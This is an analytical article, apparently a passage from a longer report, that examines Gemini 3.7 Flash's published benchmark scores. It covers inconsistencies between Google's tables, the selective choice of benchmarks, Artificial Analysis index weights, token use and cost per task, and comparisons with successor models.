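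The date probably explains the Code Arena figures, because ratings move as votes come in. The differences of 4 and 6 points are also well within the uncertainty of about 12. Ratings on GDPval-AA, the test of work from 44 occupations, moved much further. Tabbit's *Google's official benchmarks and reproduction boundaries* (2026) transcribes the table that Google published with 3.8 Flash in September. Between the August table and this one, 3.7 Flash fell from 1525 points to 1482, GPT-5.6 Terra from 1578 to 1528, and Claude Sonnet 5 from 1598 to 1584. Sonnet 5's lead over 3.7 Flash grew from 73 to 102 points in three weeks, with nominally the same models.

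The September table also has a new score of 50.6% for 3.7 Flash on OSWorld 2.0, the test of desktop work, up from 47.9%. The new score has a note that a "batch tool" was enabled, which presumably lets the agent send several actions at once. Terra stayed at 50.2%, so a change in the setup may have been enough to move Gemini from 2.3 points behind Terra to 0.4 points ahead.

### The older model's lower score

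None of this explains why 3.6 Flash is listed at 78.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in one place and 73.0% in another. A similar gap appeared in September, when Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* gave 3.7 Flash a third score on the same test, 81.6%.

| Model | Role in the comparison | Model card or launch table | Developer guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Old model, August | 78.0% | 73.0% |
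| Gemini 3.7 Flash | New model, August | 85.8% | 85.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Old model, September | 85.8% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | New model, September | 89.4% | 90.8% |

In both months, the new model's two scores are nearly the same, but the old model's score is four or five points lower in the guide, which makes the upgrade look better there. The September gain is 9.2 points in the guide and 3.6 in the launch table.

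A difference in thinking level would fit this pattern. Google Cloud lists medium as the default for all three models. If it ran each new model at high and left the old one at the default, the old model would score lower than in the card. This would also explain why 3.6 Flash's score on Humanity's Last Exam was unexpectedly low in the August guide. But the September guide repeats 3.7 Flash's August score on that exam, so Google Cloud can't have rerun everything at a lower level. Neither guide gives the thinking level used for any score.

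Google Cloud may also have used a different harness, but it doesn't name one. Google DeepMind used Terminus 2 in July and probably again in August, since the August card repeats the 78.0% for 3.6 Flash. Google Cloud could also have tested an unfinished version of the new model. It uses the name "gemini-3.7-flash" in both guides, without a version date that would help to check this.

The card's figures seem better for measuring the gain on Terminal-Bench, because Google DeepMind used the same score for 3.6 Flash in July and August. Mixing scores from different pages is risky because the gain ranges from 3.6 to 12.8 points, depending on which two scores are compared.

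### High thinking in the tests, medium by default

There is better evidence about the thinking level used in the model card. The Intelligence Index score of 56 comes from Artificial Analysis, which tested the model at all three levels before its release. Its *Google has released Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) gives both the 56 and the 65.3% on DeepSWE in LLM Reference's list as results at the high level.

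The same seems to be true of 3.6 Flash on DeepSWE. Agentpedia's *Gemini 3.6 Flash Developer Guide* (2026) says Google took its July DeepSWE scores from Datacurve's leaderboard, using the highest level listed for each model. That was high for 3.6 Flash and medium for 3.5 Flash. The August gain of 16.7 points is more trustworthy than the July gain of about 12 because it probably compares high with high, while the July gain compares different levels.

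The scores may still be misleading for developers, because anyone who switches to 3.7 Flash without choosing a level gets medium and may see worse results than those on the card.

### Who produced the scores

The August card leaves the details of each test to a separate methodology page. Google's earlier methods documents show its usual practice, though it could have changed something by August. In May, for 3.5 Flash, Google got its Gemini scores in three ways:

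| Source of the Gemini score | Examples |
|---|---|
| Google ran the test | Terminal-Bench 2.1, SWE-Bench Pro, OSWorld-Verified, CharXiv, Humanity's Last Exam |
| Google copied it from a public leaderboard | GDPval-AA, ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) |
| The benchmark's authors supplied it | Toolathlon (tool use) |

Google usually used the scores that rival companies reported for their own models, with some exceptions. It ran the long-text test itself for every model, and it took rivals' Terminal-Bench scores from the public leaderboard, using only results from the Terminus 2 agent.

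Google ran the tests fairly carefully, averaging five runs on both SWE-Bench Pro and OSWorld-Verified. On OSWorld-Verified, each run allowed one attempt per task and at most 100 steps. But for SWE-Bench Pro, Google used an internal version of the harness from Antigravity, its own coding product. The models therefore weren't all tested under the same conditions, though this doesn't necessarily bias the table toward Gemini, since rivals can choose favorable harnesses too.

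It isn't certain who measured 3.7 Flash on DeepSWE. Google used Datacurve's results in July but ran the test itself for Gemini 4 Argon in October, at the highest thinking level and in Datacurve's usual harness. The scores for 3.8 Flash, released in September, are a small clue. Google's launch table has 73.7%, and Datacurve later listed 73.8%. These could be from the same run. For example, 333 successes in 452 attempts is 73.7%, and excluding one failed attempt because of a provider fault makes it 73.8%. If Datacurve gave Google that score before the September launch, it may have done the same for 3.7 Flash in August.

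### Four rows out, fourteen in

The July card has ten rows of test scores, and the August card has twenty. Six rows are in both. Google DeepMind dropped the other four July rows and added fourteen, including FrontierCode, Code Arena, AutomationBench and GDP.pdf. The five comparisons in the August announcement used those four tests and DeepSWE.

Gemini 3.7 Flash beat 3.6 Flash in all fourteen new rows. In the six older rows, it scored higher in four and slightly lower in two. This is what one would expect if Google had picked tests the new model did well on, but twenty rows are too few to prove it.

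The four dropped rows had these scores in July:

| Test | 3.5 Flash | 3.6 Flash | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software tasks) | 55.1% | 58.7% | Grok 4.5, 64.7% |
| MLE-Bench (building machine learning models) | 49.7% | 63.9% | Claude Sonnet 5, 66.9% |
| OSWorld-Verified (desktop tasks) | 78.4% | 83.0% | Claude Sonnet 5, 81.2% |
| GDM-MRCR v2 at a million tokens (finding passages) | 26.6% | 54.0% | Not given |

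Once most models score around 90% on a benchmark, it can no longer distinguish between them, and the remaining failures may be due to errors in the test. A company also can't publish every result. Google may have left out each of these tests because it had stopped being useful, or for a less creditable reason.

### The case against SWE-Bench Pro

Critics had argued for months that SWE-Bench Pro was a poor measure of strong models. Datacurve found that its tasks were too small and many of its verdicts were wrong, and Cognition claimed that FrontierCode's grading was far more accurate. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* (2026) reported Datacurve's finding that leading models scored within a 30-point range on SWE-Bench Pro but were spread across 70 points on DeepSWE. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-Bench Pro and zero on DeepSWE, which VentureBeat took as a sign that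 some cheaper models do too well on easier and possibly contaminated tests.

These critics had something to gain, since Datacurve and Cognition each offer a competing benchmark. Haiku's zero is weak evidence of contamination, because a much harder test would produce the same result even without contamination.

But Google's own July table supports the complaint about narrow differences. The six models in it were within 10.5 points of each other on SWE-Bench Pro, while their DeepSWE scores spanned 55 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash were less than a point apart on SWE-Bench Pro, but on DeepSWE 3.1 Pro scored 12% and 3.5 Flash scored 37%.

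### The gain that Google left out

The September developer guide lists a SWE-Bench Pro score of 60.4% for 3.7 Flash, 1.7 points above the July score for 3.6 Flash. On a test of 700 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.6 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

| Upgrade | Gain on SWE-Bench Pro | Gain on DeepSWE v1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 to 3.6 Flash | 3.6 points | 11.6 points |
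| 3.6 to 3.7 Flash | 1.7 points | 16.7 points |
| 3.7 to 3.8 Flash | 1.2 points | 8.4 points |

The missing SWE-Bench Pro row would have weakened Google's August claim of "strong gains" in "debugging and issue resolution", because that test is the closest in its July table to measuring issue resolution. The row would also have shown 3.7 Flash behind Claude Sonnet 5, which had 63.2% in July, whereas 3.7 Flash led Sonnet 5 by 11.5 points on DeepSWE.

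The small gain on SWE-Bench Pro could have innocent explanations. If the benchmark rejects many correct solutions, a better model's score will rise less than it should. That can't fully explain the small gain, because Grok 4.5 scored 64.7%, compared with 60.4% for 3.7 Flash. The 60.4% may also be too low. It comes from the guide that puts 3.7 Flash four points below the card on Terminal-Bench. If the SWE-Bench Pro score is also four points too low, the real gain would be about 6 points.

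Both test results could also be accurate. Gemini 3.7 Flash may have become much better at long tasks, where it has to plan and keep track of many requirements, and only slightly better at shorter fixes. If so, a team that mostly fixes small bugs should expect a much smaller improvement than the one on DeepSWE.

Google kept using SWE-Bench Pro after Datacurve published its criticism in May, which doesn't fit well with a decision to retire a bad test. In July, Google promoted 3.5 Flash-Lite with a score of 54.2%, against 49.6% for 3 Flash, and Google Cloud used the test again in September. Different teams may have disagreed about its value. Google DeepMind's card also refers readers to the methodology page for more benchmarks, so it may have reported the score there. Still, the table most readers saw left out the coding test on which 3.7 Flash appears to have improved least.

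### The other three dropped rows

OSWorld-Verified is the clearest example of a test retired for ordinary reasons. Google replaced it in the card with OSWorld 2.0, which left far more room to measure progress because 3.6 Flash scored 33.8% on it, compared with 83.0% on the old test. Google also gave up a lead by switching, since Gemini 3.6 Flash had led the July table on OSWorld-Verified, but 3.7 Flash scored slightly below Terra on OSWorld 2.0.

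The omission of MLE-Bench is harder to judge. The benchmark wasn't close to saturated, and 3.6 Flash had gained 14.2 points on it, but it is expensive to run. According to Agentpedia, Google used 30 problems with two runs each, and gave the agent internet access, an H100 (a powerful AI chip) and up to 256 tool calls. With only 23 days between releases, Google may have decided not to repeat the test, or it may have repeated it and left out the result because it was disappointing.

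Of the four omitted results, the million-token one looks most likely to have been unwelcome, though there is no direct evidence that it was. Saturation doesn't seem to explain the omission, because 3.6 Flash scored 54.0% and left plenty of room to improve. Cost doesn't seem to explain it either, because Google owns the test and ran the shorter version for the August card. Google said in May that rivals had no scores in that row because the full-length test didn't fit into their context windows. That may be a reason to leave the test out of a comparison table, but Google DeepMind still included it in July.

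### How much selection could explain

If Google had compared two equally good models on 40 tests and published only the 14 with the largest gains, those gains would average about one standard error by luck alone. FrontierCode's gain of 1.3 to 1.9 standard errors isn't far above that. The gains on AutomationBench and Code Arena, at nearly six standard errors each, are far larger than this kind of selection could produce.

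So the improvement is real on some of the tests, but the choice of tests can mislead even when the gains aren't due to chance. If a model has improved at office workflows and web design but not at long-text retrieval, a table made up mostly of tests of the first two will make it seem better overall than it is.

Google included unflattering results. It kept GDPval-AA, where all three rivals were ahead, and both CharXiv results, where 3.7 Flash did slightly worse than 3.6 Flash. It also added Agents' Last Exam, where the gain was small and Sonnet 5 led by 7 points.

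Google's September table omits FrontierCode, Code Arena and AutomationBench, three of the four headline tests of coding and business work from August. Cognition measured 3.8 Flash slightly below 3.7 Flash on FrontierCode, and Arena found the same on Code Arena. Tabbit notes that 3.8 Flash beats 3.7 Flash in every row Google did print. Google may not have had the two lower scores by 2 September, since the Code Arena figure dates from three days later. But a reader who followed only Google's tables would have seen uninterrupted progress, partly because the tests changed with each release.

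In September, Google replaced 3.7 Flash's August score of 90.7% on Harvey's legal work with the share of tasks on which the model met every criterion, which was 8.8%. The new figure is more informative because it gives a much better idea of how rarely a lawyer could expect a complete piece of work. 3.7 Flash was still ahead of Sonnet 5, at 5.0%, and Terra, at 0.8%.

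## Outside tests, speed and cost per task

The fullest tests of Gemini 3.7 Flash from outside Google come from Artificial Analysis. On the company's Intelligence Index, 3.7 Flash scored 56 at high thinking, compared with 52 for 3.6 Flash at the same level. 3.7 Flash scored 53 at medium thinking and 51 at low thinking.

The 4-point rise on the index is smaller than the gains of 9 to 17 points on Google's headline tests. The two results are compatible because the index included none of those tests in August.

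### Inside the Intelligence Index

The index is a weighted average. Artificial Analysis (2026) published the weights in June, and at the August launch it gave 3.7 Flash's gain over 3.6 Flash on three of the nine tests:

| Test | Kind of work | Weight | Gain | Added to the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | Files from 44 occupations | 20% | 103 Elo | 1.0 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line tasks | 16% | 8 points | 1.3 points |
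| τ³-Banking | Banking tasks with tools | 14% | 3 points | 0.4 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert exam questions | 12% | Not given | |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual knowledge | 12% | Not given | |
| SciCode | Programming | 8% | Not given | |
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | 6% | Not given | |
| CritPt | Physics problems | 6% | Not given | |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning about long texts | 6% | Not given | |

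Artificial Analysis converts Elo ratings to percentages so that it can average them with other percentage scores. It subtracts 500 from the rating and divides the result by 2,000, so 3.6 Flash's rating of 1422 becomes 46.1% and 3.7 Flash's 1525 becomes 51.3%. The gain of 103 Elo therefore adds 5.2 points to the test score and, at a weight of 20%, about 1 point to the index.

The first three tests account for about 2.7 points of the index's 4-point rise. The other six make up half of the index and account for the remaining 1.3 points, so their scores must have risen by about 2.5 points on average. That average is rough because Artificial Analysis rounds its index scores, so the index's true rise could be anywhere from 3 to 5 points.

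Scores on some of the six benchmarks had little room to rise. *A Flash model just landed at #3* (2026), from the AI leaderboard newsletter The Aggregate Digest, gives 3.7 Flash 94.55% on GPQA Diamond. A perfect score would have added only another 0.3 points to the index. AA-Omniscience depends on what a model knows, and the two models have the same knowledge cutoff.

Humanity's Last Exam may have contributed more. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) reported that 3.6 Flash scored 38% on it at high thinking. That is close to the 37.4% in Google Cloud's developer guide, so Google Cloud now seems less likely to have got its low figure by running 3.6 Flash with less reasoning. If 3.7 Flash also scored the guide's 45.7% in Artificial Analysis' run, this exam would account for most of the missing 1.3 points.

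An average also dilutes a large gain on a single test. Artificial Analysis later added its version of AutomationBench to the index with a weight of 5%, so a gain as large as the 13.4 points on Zapier's leaderboard would raise the index by only 0.7 points.

The gain to use for 3.7 Flash over 3.6 Flash is 4 points, from 52 to 56. Subtracting 3.6 Flash's July launch score of 50 gives 6 points, but that score predates a change in the tests. On 6 August, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to a newer version of the banking test and replaced the AI models that grade three other tests, which probably raised 3.6 Flash from 50 to 52. Most models' scores moved by less than a point, and one moved by 2.7.

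### More tokens, written faster

Before the release, Artificial Analysis measured 3.7 Flash at about 340 output tokens per second, nearly three times the speed of GPT-5.6 Terra. The model took an average of 1.7 minutes per task on the index. No other model had both a higher score and a shorter time, so the company placed it on the *Pareto frontier* of intelligence and time.

3.6 Flash had written more slowly in its own pre-release test, at 304 tokens per second, but it needed only 1.3 minutes per task. The new model must therefore have written more. Artificial Analysis gets the time by dividing a task's output tokens by the output speed, so multiplying the two figures gives the tokens back:

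- 3.6 Flash: 1.3 × 60 × 304 ≈ 24,000 tokens per task
- 3.7 Flash: 1.7 × 60 × 340 ≈ 35,000 tokens per task

A later figure supports the second estimate. Artificial Analysis' *Google has released Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) reports that 3.8 Flash uses 48,000 tokens per task, 30% more than 3.7 Flash. That works out to about 37,000 for 3.7 Flash.

Gemini 3.7 Flash used roughly 50% more output tokens than 3.6 Flash. In July, Google had promoted 3.6 Flash partly because it used 17% fewer output tokens on this index than 3.5 Flash. By the same arithmetic, 3.5 Flash used about 29,000, so 3.7 Flash more than reversed that reduction within a month.

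The 1.7-minute time also changed. In September, Artificial Analysis gave 2.2 minutes for the same model, probably because the public service was slower than the version it had tested before the launch. A later Artificial Analysis page lists 279 tokens per second at high thinking, and generating 37,000 tokens at that speed takes 2.2 minutes.

The launch figures show 3.7 Flash about 30% slower per task than 3.6 Flash, but the September figures suggest the two were about equal. According to the September post, 3.8 Flash at low thinking took 0.8 minutes, roughly a third as long as 3.6 Flash at high. That would put 3.6 Flash at about 2.4 minutes, slightly slower than 3.7 Flash and nearly double its own July figure. Google's service for 3.6 Flash may have slowed down, or Artificial Analysis may have measured the model's token use again.

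A user would wait longer than these times, which leave out the delay before the model starts to answer and the time its tools take to run, such as five minutes for a test suite started by a coding agent. The delay before an answer depends heavily on the thinking level. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.7 Flash vs Claude 4.5 Haiku* lists about 10 seconds at high, 4 at medium and less than 1 at low.

### Half the price, 30% off the bill

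Artificial Analysis calculates cost per task by adding up the cost of a model's input, reasoning and answers on each test, dividing by the number of tasks, and averaging the results across tests with the same weights as the index.

At high thinking, 3.7 Flash cost $0.40 per task, which Artificial Analysis reported as 30% less than 3.6 Flash. But Google's introductory price per token for 3.7 Flash was half of 3.6 Flash's original price, so the cost would have fallen by 50% if the two models had used the same number of tokens.

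If 3.7 Flash's cost of $0.40 per task is 30% less than 3.6 Flash's, then 3.6 Flash cost about $0.57 per task. At 3.7 Flash's price per token, which is half as much, 3.6 Flash would have cost about $0.29. So at the same price per token, 3.7 Flash would cost about 40% more per task.

The two models had the same price per token. A footnote in Google DeepMind's model card extends the discount to 3.6 Flash, so a customer who switched to 3.7 Flash after the launch and kept the thinking level at high would have paid more per task. Google worded its announcement carefully, calling the new price half of the "original" 3.6 Flash cost.

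The 40% may be too high. According to Artificial Analysis' September post, 3.8 Flash at low thinking cost $0.24 per task, 30% less than 3.6 Flash at high. That implies 3.6 Flash cost about $0.34 rather than $0.29, so 3.7 Flash would cost only about 17% more. The post doesn't explain the change, but caching may be the cause. Google charges 90% less for text still cached from a recent request, and Artificial Analysis now calculates costs from live measurements of how often cached text is reused. A model's cost per task can therefore change after launch even if its price and behavior stay the same.

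At $3.75 per million, 37,000 output tokens cost about $0.14, or about a third of the $0.40 cost per task. The rest is the cost of input, most of it probably text that the model rereads during agent tasks. Each extra step an agent takes adds to that input cost, even if the model writes only a line.

The introductory price ends on 31 December 2026, after which every token costs twice as much. The same task would then cost about $0.80 with 3.7 Flash, compared with the $0.53 Artificial Analysis measured for GPT-5.6 Terra in September. Gemini API users wouldn't pay the $0.80, because Google has redirected their requests for 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash since October. They would pay about $1.16 per task for 3.8 Flash at high thinking, twice its present $0.58.

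### How much the extra computation bought

Google says that 3.7 Flash "thinks more diligently", and the token counts are consistent with this. It is therefore unclear whether Google improved the model or mostly let it work for longer.

Artificial Analysis' results at different thinking levels give a rough answer, because they allow the models to be compared at the same cost. All costs here are at the introductory price, and the cost for 3.6 Flash is the range worked out above.

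| Model and thinking level | Intelligence Index | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, high | 52 | $0.29 to $0.34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, low | 51 | $0.16 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, medium | 53 | $0.26 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, high | 56 | $0.40 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 52 | $0.24 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, medium | 57 | $0.41 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 59 | $0.58 |

At medium thinking, 3.7 Flash scored one point higher than 3.6 Flash did at high thinking, and it cost less. A straight line between 3.7 Flash's medium and high results gives scores of about 53.5 at $0.29 per task and 54.7 at $0.34, so it was roughly 1.5 to 2.7 points better than 3.6 Flash for the same money. The rest of the 4-point gain, about a third to two thirds of it, came with higher spending.

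This estimate relies on rounded scores. The second part of the gain is still real, because users couldn't get it from 3.6 Flash, which has no thinking level above high. More thinking doesn't reliably help a model, and 3.6 Flash did best on FrontierCode at medium. Getting better answers from 12,000 more tokens is therefore an improvement in the model, though users still pay for those tokens.

Customers who were satisfied with 3.6 Flash could instead use 3.7 Flash to save money. At low thinking, it scored within a point of the old model at about half the cost.

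The same calculation isn't possible for DeepSWE or AutomationBench, since Google published one score per model and no token counts. But a higher cost per attempt may be worth paying if more attempts succeed. Google makes a similar argument when it says that the model needs fewer retries. Suppose that 3.7 Flash cost 40% or 17% more per attempt on these tests too, with both models at the same price per token. The cost of each successful task would then change like this:

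| Test | Increase in successes | Cost per success if attempts cost 40% more | Cost per success if attempts cost 17% more |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | 79% | 22% lower | 35% lower |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 34% | 4% higher | 13% lower |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 10% | 27% higher | 6% higher |

The upgrade is worth the extra tokens on work that the old model usually failed. On work that it usually got right, like the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, the extra tokens mostly add expense because there are few failures left to remove. The upgrade is still worthwhile there if a failure costs more than the tokens, for instance because an engineer has to find and undo it.

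### Third place on another ranking

The Aggregate, a site that merges many leaderboards into one rating, gave a very different result. The day after the launch, The Aggregate Digest ranked 3.7 Flash third among all models, one point behind GPT-5.5 Pro, level with Claude Opus 5, and 36 points above 3.6 Flash. The next issue's headline listed it in first place.

This seems far too generous, since Claude Opus 5 led Artificial Analysis' index with 63, seven points above 3.7 Flash. The newsletter itself warned that it had only 65 leaderboards for the new model, compared with 220 for Opus 5. 3.7 Flash ranked first on four boards, and its scores on three of them (long-text retrieval, long videos and AutomationBench) are identical to those in Google's launch table. A new model is at first judged largely on results that its maker chose to publish, so its average is likely to start too high.

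The fourth first place was on MMMU-Pro, a test of reasoning about images that Artificial Analysis ran. 3.7 Flash scored 85.49%, the best of 240 entries. Weak vision therefore probably doesn't explain its flat results on charts and videos, where it may have had little left to gain.

The newsletter is more useful on the model's weaknesses because it compares each score with what a model of the same overall rating usually gets. 3.7 Flash fell furthest below expectation on three Agent Arena leaderboards, which cover how often users praise an agent or complain about it, how it recovers from failed commands, and how easily users can steer it. The newsletter attributed the model's third place to its results on long texts and images, not to "sustained agentic work".

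This is awkward for Google, which promoted the model for agent work and said that it adapts better to roadblocks and follows instructions more faithfully. But it doesn't refute those claims, because Google compared 3.7 Flash with 3.6 Flash, while the newsletter compared it with what one would expect of the third-best model in the world. If that rating was inflated, the expectations were too. The model could have improved a lot at recovering from failed commands and still have fallen short of what the newsletter expected.

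### Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4

Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced 3.7 Flash as the newest Flash model on 2 September. Google DeepMind describes it as based on 3.7 Flash. It scored 73.7% on DeepSWE, which means it solved nine to ten more of the 113 tasks than 3.7 Flash. Vellum noted that this was within 0.3 points of Claude Opus 5's score. It also reported that Google had worked with Datacurve, the benchmark's maker, on a chart of DeepSWE scores and costs, which makes it more likely that Datacurve measured Google's September scores.

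Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* promised the new model "at the same speed and low cost of 3.7". The price per token was the same, but Artificial Analysis found that the average cost per task had risen from $0.40 to $0.58 and the time per task from 2.2 to 2.5 minutes. 9to5Google (2026) reported that the model takes extra reasoning steps, calls tools repeatedly and may use more tokens at higher effort levels.

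The results followed the same pattern as in August. At high thinking, 3.8 Flash scored 59 on the index, 3 points above 3.7 Flash. At medium, it scored 57 for $0.41 per task, one point more than 3.7 Flash at almost the same cost. At the lowest setting, 3.7 Flash may have been the better buy, scoring 51 for $0.16, while 3.8 Flash scored 52 for $0.24. 3.8 Flash gained the most on the banking test, where it scored 45%, up 12 points.

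3.7 Flash stayed slightly ahead of its successor on FrontierCode and Code Arena, but its lead over the whole field on AutomationBench was gone by the autumn. Google DeepMind lists these later scores on Zapier's version of the test:

| Model | AutomationBench |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 53.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 51.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.4% |
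| Gemini 3.7 Flash (August) | 30.4% |

These models are mostly larger and more expensive, so they don't directly replace a Flash model, but they show that 30.4% was a leading score only briefly. By 18 November, Google had followed Argon and Carbon with Gemini 4 Neon, which Artificial Analysis rated slightly above Carbon and found to cost about 17% less per task.

Newer coding tests also use much longer tasks than DeepSWE. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a September benchmark of 34 tasks, such as rewriting the version-control program git in another programming language, with up to 20 hours for each. Argon scored 55.0% and Carbon 61.2%. There is no result for 3.7 Flash, which had already been superseded when this version came out, so the benchmark doesn't show whether the model's progress on long tasks extends beyond a few hundred lines of code.

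### Why 56 can't be compared with newer scores

Gemini 3.7 Flash's score of 56 on the Intelligence Index isn't directly comparable with the 50 that Google DeepMind's table gives Gemini 4 Argon, because Artificial Analysis has since rebuilt the index. None of the nine August tests remains in the same version. The current index includes FrontierCode 2.0, GDP.pdf and AutomationBench-AA, so it is closer than the old one to the work that Google advertised in August.

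On version 4.3, an intermediate version of its tests, Artificial Analysis lists 3.7 Flash at high thinking with a score of 39 and a cost of $0.93 per task. The score was lower and the cost higher because the new tests were harder and took more tokens, about 58,000 per task, not because the model had become worse or its prices had risen.

They also changed which models looked cheap. In September, 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol at its extra-high setting both scored 59, and Artificial Analysis called 3.8 Flash the cheapest model at that level. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.8 Flash vs GPT-5.6 Sol* uses version 4.3.2 of the index:

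| | Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index v4.3.2 | 41 | 44 |
| Price per million output tokens | $3.75 | $20.00 |
| Output tokens per task | 71,000 | 20,000 |
| Cost per task | $1.24 | $1.18 |

Sol's tokens cost more than five times as much, but it used so few that its tasks cost slightly less, even with Google's discount still in effect.
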